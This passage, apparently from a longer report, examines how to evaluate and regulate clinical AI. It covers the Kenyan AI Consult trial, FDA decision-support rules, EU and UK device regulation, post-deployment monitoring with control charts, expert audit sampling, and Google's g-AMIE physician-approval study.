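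The Kenyan trial gives some reason to doubt that better-rated notes mean better treatment. The panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated those written with AI Consult higher. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 for the treatment plan. But the researchers found no significant difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics or whether patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost.

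Abaluck and colleagues compared the judgements of academic physicians who saw only the patients' records with those of physicians who had examined the patients. For 59 selected patients, the share of plans in which the academic physicians found errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after LLM feedback. For the physicians who had examined those patients, it fell by only 3.6 points, which was not a significant difference. Across all 450 patients whom the examining physicians assessed, the reduction was 0.9 points, although they had found errors in 64% of the original plans. The health workers said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

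Laboratory tests provided another check that did not depend on opinion. The feedback led health workers to order 27 extra tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one of each was positive. It also prevented 30 unnecessary malaria tests, but treatment did not match the test results significantly better than before.

The academic physicians may still have been right about some patients. Much of their disagreement with the treating physicians concerned high blood pressure, for which the LLM recommended more treatment. Treating it can prevent a stroke years later. A physician dealing with today's complaint might undervalue that benefit, and a 14-day trial is too short to detect it. For ethical reasons, the health workers' plans never affected the patients' care, so the study cannot show who was right.

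A process measure is a reasonable substitute for an outcome if earlier trials have shown that the process helps patients and if the system cannot improve the measure just by improving the notes. One measure that meets both conditions is whether a patient with a positive malaria test receives the right drug at the right dose. A reviewer's opinion of notes that the software helped to write does not meet the second condition.

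Finding more disease does not always mean that patients do better. *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of ten studies of AI in routine outpatient care. One tool that reads electrocardiograms increased new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart (odds ratio 1.32), but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients showed a benefit. Two trials are too few to support the title's claim that AI fails to improve these outcomes.

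Outcomes that depend on patient satisfaction can also mislead. In the 2025 Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. If researchers had counted visits to other clinics as failures, a tool that stopped needless antibiotics might have seemed harmful. In the later trial, physicians judged each event, which reduced this risk.

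### When the tested model is out of date

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and OpenAI had released better models by the time the results appeared a year later. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Hardware and software for screening change more slowly, but MASAI began recruiting in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara.

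Some of these findings should still hold for newer models. The number of patients whose treatment fails, the time clinicians have and their reluctance to act on alerts do not depend much on which LLM writes the advice. Newer models probably give more accurate advice, but more than nine in ten red alerts already contained sound advice, so a better model would help mainly by detecting problems that GPT-4o missed or by making clinicians more likely to act.

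A more accurate model may help patients less if it responds more slowly. Penda chose GPT-4o because it judged a fast response more important than the extra accuracy of models that reason at length. In early tests, late alerts were less useful because clinicians had often already explained the next steps to the patient.

Developers can compare the old and new models by running both on the same stored cases and having physicians judge the advice, but this cannot show how clinicians will respond to it. To find out, a clinic network could randomise its clinicians to the old or new version whenever it upgrades. However, two versions of a tool will usually differ less in their effect on patients than a tool and no tool, so such a trial would need even more patients than the trials above.

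## Approval, monitoring and expert audit after a system is in use

In the United States, a developer may not have to show a regulator any of the evidence described so far if clinicians can check the software's advice. Congress exempted some decision support software from medical device regulation in 2016, assuming that professionals who can check a recommendation need less protection from it.

### The independent-review test

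Section 360j(o) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code sets four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and published guidelines. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also enable the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. The first condition rules out most of the image classifiers in the earlier sections, but an LLM that answers a doctor's typed questions might qualify.

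The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how to apply these conditions. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and makes a minor correction to the version issued on 6 January. That version replaced stricter guidance from 2022, under which software had to offer more than one option, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also tolerates some risk scores, such as a patient's risk of a future heart attack, but not the risk of one in the next 24 hours.

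The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating who the software is for and which data it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, which patients' data they trained it on and how it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant details, including which data are missing.

Two of the FDA's examples fail this condition. One is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer does not disclose all the inputs, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but users cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match their patient.

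The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a medical device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its advice. The agency is concerned about automation bias, but cites only a 2004 conference paper as evidence, as Cooley complains. Better evidence now exists, and it suggests that automation bias also affects less urgent decisions. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had 75 minutes for six patients, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

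Advice that its user cannot judge could probably pass the test on paper. Both developers in the FDA's examples could fix the stated faults by disclosing more, without showing that anyone can use the information to spot a wrong recommendation. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. Its definition of a health professional includes practical nurses and social workers as well as doctors. A nurse practitioner could read an AI's diagnosis of lupus in a patient, with the guidelines, inputs and validation results attached, and understand every sentence but still not know whether the diagnosis is correct.

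The FDA expects the intended user to have enough time and training to understand the basis of the advice, so on a stricter reading, software aimed at people without that training should fail. That reading fits the purpose of the law better, since someone who cannot judge the advice has little choice but to rely on it. But developers write the statement of intended use, and a label that names "clinicians" covers both rheumatologists and nurse practitioners.

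The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether risks are greater when the user is a patient, or a generalist instead of a specialist. The agency also notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

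The US health secretary can end the exemption for a particular type of software after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. But exempt software does not go through the FDA's checks before sale, so the evidence would probably have to come from hospitals or independent researchers.

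### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no comparable exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. Prof. Valmed received its CE mark under these rules.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the EU's AI Act classes any AI device that needs a notified body as high-risk. The maker of such a device must therefore also meet the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight, logging, accuracy and monitoring after sale. These were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The device rules apply in the meantime.

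The rules may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices and handling AI within the ordinary device assessment. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission also wants to keep software that has little effect on patients out of high-risk classes.

In Great Britain, software for diagnosis or treatment is regulated as a medical device, with no equivalent of the US exemption or the EU's AI Act. The regulations date from 2002, derive from older EU directives, and let makers certify much low-risk software themselves. Great Britain also accepts devices with an EU CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since June 2025, makers who sell in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use. In September 2025, the British regulator, the MHRA,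 set up a commission to recommend rules for AI in healthcare. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is one of the researchers in the Kenyan trial.

### Approving updates in advance

Regulators approve a specific version of a device, but AI developers may want to update it every few months. In the US, they can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan states which changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what results they will accept. They can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

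For example, the developer of a retinal screening program might plan to retrain it each year on images from new cameras. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85% on images not used in training, with separate minimums for each camera. An update that met these minimums could be released immediately, but one that added glaucoma detection would need a new application.

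Every update has to meet the same fixed limits, because if each version could be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 92% to 87%. The test images also need replacing from time to time, because a developer who tries many versions on the same images will eventually find one that does well by luck.

These plans work less well when another company controls the underlying model. A clinic's software may send questions to an LLM that its developer changes without the clinic's knowledge. The clinic or its software supplier can detect some changes by rerunning a fixed set of cases every week and comparing the answers. The FDA is asking how device makers should detect such changes. It is also asking whether LLM developers could give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could then refer to in their applications.

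The EU's AI Act also allows changes that the developer specified at the first assessment. But its transition rules may discourage other improvements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a type of system is lawfully on the market before the new deadline, its developer can keep selling it without the additional duties until the design changes significantly. A developer could therefore save money by leaving an outdated model in place.

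The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the agency has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. For people who cannot check the advice, the exchange is reasonable only if the monitoring can detect harm and someone has the authority to switch the system off.

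### What to monitor

| What the hospital tracks | What a change might mean | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A laboratory has new equipment or units | Same day |
| Share of patients with an alert | More illness, or a fault in the inputs | Same day |
| Share of alerts that clinicians override | Worse advice, or tired clinicians | Within days |
| Calibration | The stated risks have become too high or too low | When diagnoses are known |
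| Outcomes in each subgroup | The system is failing some patients | Slowest, because cases are few |

A model's inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because checking them doesn't require knowing patients' diagnoses. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes 88 times larger. A risk model that doesn't convert the units will assess healthy people as if their kidneys had failed. Checking the average creatinine value would reveal the fault within hours.

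Override rates are hard to interpret. If clinicians used to reject 30% of recommendations and now reject 10%, the recommendations may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped reading them. A hospital can tell which only by having experts review some of the recommendations that clinicians accepted.

Calibration and outcomes are the most informative measures to monitor, but they depend on diagnoses that may take months. Small numbers of cases also limit what they can show about subgroups. If the system predicts five cases a month in one ethnic group, chance alone will often produce anything from two to eight. The hospital would have to combine many months of data to notice that the real rate had risen by half.

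### A control chart for alerts

All of these measures vary from week to week, so a hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. Factories have long used control charts for this purpose. For the share of patients with an alert, a common rule is to investigate any week in which the share falls outside

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of patients that week.

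The system in the first section flagged 170 of 1,000 patients. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a week, the limits are 17% ± 3.6 points, or 13.4% to 20.6%. The hospital would investigate a week with 210 alerts but not one with 190. If nothing has changed, the share of patients flagged will cross a limit by chance in about one week in 370.

The rule detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If a fault raises the underlying alert rate from 17% to 20%, the hospital's weekly rate has about a one in three chance of crossing the upper limit, so the hospital will notice after three weeks on average. A clinic with 50 patients a week has limits of about 1% and 33%, and would take more than a year on average to notice the same fault. It could notice sooner by using a chart that adds up small deviations over time, or by pooling its data with other clinics that use the same software.

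A point outside the limits shows that something has changed, but not what. A flu epidemic and a broken blood analyser can both raise the alert rate. The rate can also stay steady while the system gets worse, if it starts missing some ill patients and raises as many new false alarms for others.

### When a correct alert looks wrong

Outcome data become misleading once clinicians act on the alerts, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look like a false alarm (discussed in the section on reference standards). Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that this effect would make successful prognostic models look less accurate.

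Suppose a system flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors treat every flagged patient, which prevents 60% of the deteriorations in that group.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
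| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The system has prevented 60 deteriorations, but its performance is worse on every measure. A hospital that judged it by these records might switch it off.

Retraining on the records can do more harm. The new model would predict a 20% risk for patients like the 200. If the hospital alerts doctors only when the predicted risk is above 30%, the alerts for these patients stop, doctors stop giving the treatment, and deteriorations rise from 60 to 120. The next round of retraining would raise the predicted risk back to 50%, and the alerts would return.

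This bias is in the opposite direction to the incorporation bias described earlier, in which clinicians believe false alarms and record diseases that patients don't have. Both biases can affect the same system, and the hospital cannot tell from its ordinary records which one is larger.

One remedy is to withhold some alerts at random, so that the patients whose alerts are hidden resemble those whose doctors saw the alert. If the software hides one alert in ten, 20 of the 200 patients get ordinary care, and about 10 of them deteriorate. This matches the true risk of 50%, though with only 20 patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

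However, alerts could have prevented six of those ten deteriorations. To narrow the interval to 10 points either side, the hospital would have to withhold about 96 alerts and allow about 29 preventable deteriorations. Withholding alerts is hard to justify if the hospital knows that they help. It is easier to justify when a system is new and nobody knows whether acting on its alerts does more good than harm, the same uncertainty that justifies a randomised trial. An ethics committee would have to approve the plan in either case. A hospital group that cannot switch the system on everywhere at once can avoid some of the ethical difficulty by choosing at random which hospitals go first, since the others would have had to wait anyway.

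The alternative is causal adjustment, in which researchers estimate what would have happened without treatment. If earlier trials have shown that the treatment prevents 60% of deteriorations, the recorded risk of 20% implies an untreated risk of 20%/(1 − 0.6), or 50%. Researchers can also look at flagged patients whose doctors ignored the alert, giving more weight to those who resemble the treated patients.

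Causal adjustment does not withhold alerts from anyone, but it relies on assumptions that the hospital may be unable to check. If the treatment prevents only 40% of deteriorations at this hospital, the untreated risk is 33%, not 50%. Doctors also tend to ignore alerts about patients who look well, so the untreated patients will make the risk seem too low unless the records show what the doctors saw. This method raises an ethical concern too, because a wrong adjustment could harm future patients.

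### Expert audit of a sample

Experts can review some of the system's recommendations without waiting for outcomes. The FDA's discussion paper includes periodic review of a sample by clinicians as one form of monitoring. A hospital that cannot afford a specialist for every patient may be able to pay one to review a few hundred cases a year.

Suppose the specialist finds no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen cases. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

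upper 95% limit = 3/n

so 300 cases without a serious error rule out an error rate above about 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the specialist would have to review 3,000 cases. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 serious errors a year if the system advises on 100,000 patients a year. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only 70%, the limit rises to 3/(0.7 × 300), or 1.4%. Reviewers can miss fewer errors by writing down their own diagnosis before they see the system's, and by looking up what later happened to the patient.

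Random sampling wastes much of the specialist's time on easy cases. A hospital may prefer to concentrate on risky ones, using a doubt signal such as disagreement between repeated runs. It then has to reweight the results, because its sample no longer resembles its patients:

| | All cases | Reviewed | Serious errors found | Cases each review represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 |
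| Low risk | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |

The specialist found errors in 21 of 300 cases, or 7%. But the 20 high-risk errors represent 100 errors among all the high-risk cases, and the one low-risk error represents 90 among all the low-risk cases. The estimated total is 190 errors in 10,000 cases, or 1.9%. Without reweighting, the hospital would think the error rate was almost four times this estimate. It might also think the system had deteriorated if high-risk cases made up more of the following year's sample.

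Almost half of the estimated total comes from a single low-risk error, so the estimate is very imprecise. If the specialist had found no low-risk errors, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 3% among low-risk cases, or 270 errors. A hospital that reviews few low-risk cases therefore cannot learn much about its overall error rate, however many high-risk cases it reviews. It would also miss errors in cases where the doubt signal wrongly indicated low risk.

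### Approval before the patient sees the advice

An audit finds errors after patients have received the advice. Google has tested an arrangement in which a physician must approve each recommendation before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call this asynchronous oversight because the physician can review the case after the consultation, without having attended it.

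The system, guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE), runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A separate program checks every reply and removes any individual medical advice. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. The overseeing physician sees these next to the full transcript, can edit them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

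Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios in which actors played patients in text conversations. They compared g-AMIE with two groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience. All three took histories without giving advice, and drafted notes and messages. More experienced primary care physicians then oversaw their work, and independent physicians rated the results without knowing which of the three had produced them.

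The raters preferred g-AMIE's history-taking, case summaries, and proposed diagnoses and plans to those of both groups of clinicians. The final decisions, after the overseeing physicians' review, were also better with g-AMIE. Physicians spent less time overseeing it than full consultations had taken in earlier research, though a comparison across studies is weaker evidence than one within a single trial.

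The rules probably put the clinicians at a disadvantage, because doctors don't usually interview patients by text while avoiding any mention of what might be wrong. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures. They had more years of practice on average, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that they may also have been more used to this kind of restricted interview. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities, so it supports using g-AMIE to prepare cases for a physician but doesn't show that g-AMIE would do better than clinicians working normally.

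Approval can catch errors visible in the file. A physician who reads the transcript may notice that the plan includes amoxicillin although the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, or that the note describes chest pain the patient never reported. The physician may also recognise an implausible diagnosis, a wrong dose or a missing test. When a patient or nurse cannot judge the advice, approval assigns the check to someone better able to do it.

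Other errors are hard to detect because the file lacks the relevant facts. If g-AMIE never asks about recent travel, the transcript won't show that the patient has returned from a country with malaria, although an alert physician might notice the missing question. A rash that the patient describes badly, or a swollen abdomen that nobody has touched, is even harder to detect. The overseeing physician may also make the same mistake as the system, or accept a well-written draft too readily, as clinicians did in the experiments on automation bias.

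Delay is another danger, because a patient who needs an ambulance may come to harm before a physician reviews the file. Such a system therefore needs a way to send emergencies to a person immediately. The physician also has to notice anything the note leaves out. In one case from the study, g-AMIE's note failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care.

A hospital that relies on physicians to approve AI drafts can measure how well they catch errors by adding invented cases with known errors to their queue, much as airports test staff by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. If physicians approve 12 of 40 dangerous drafts, approval stops about 70% of errors of that kind. Counts of drafts approved or edited in ordinary work don't measure this, because nobody has counted the errors physicians missed.
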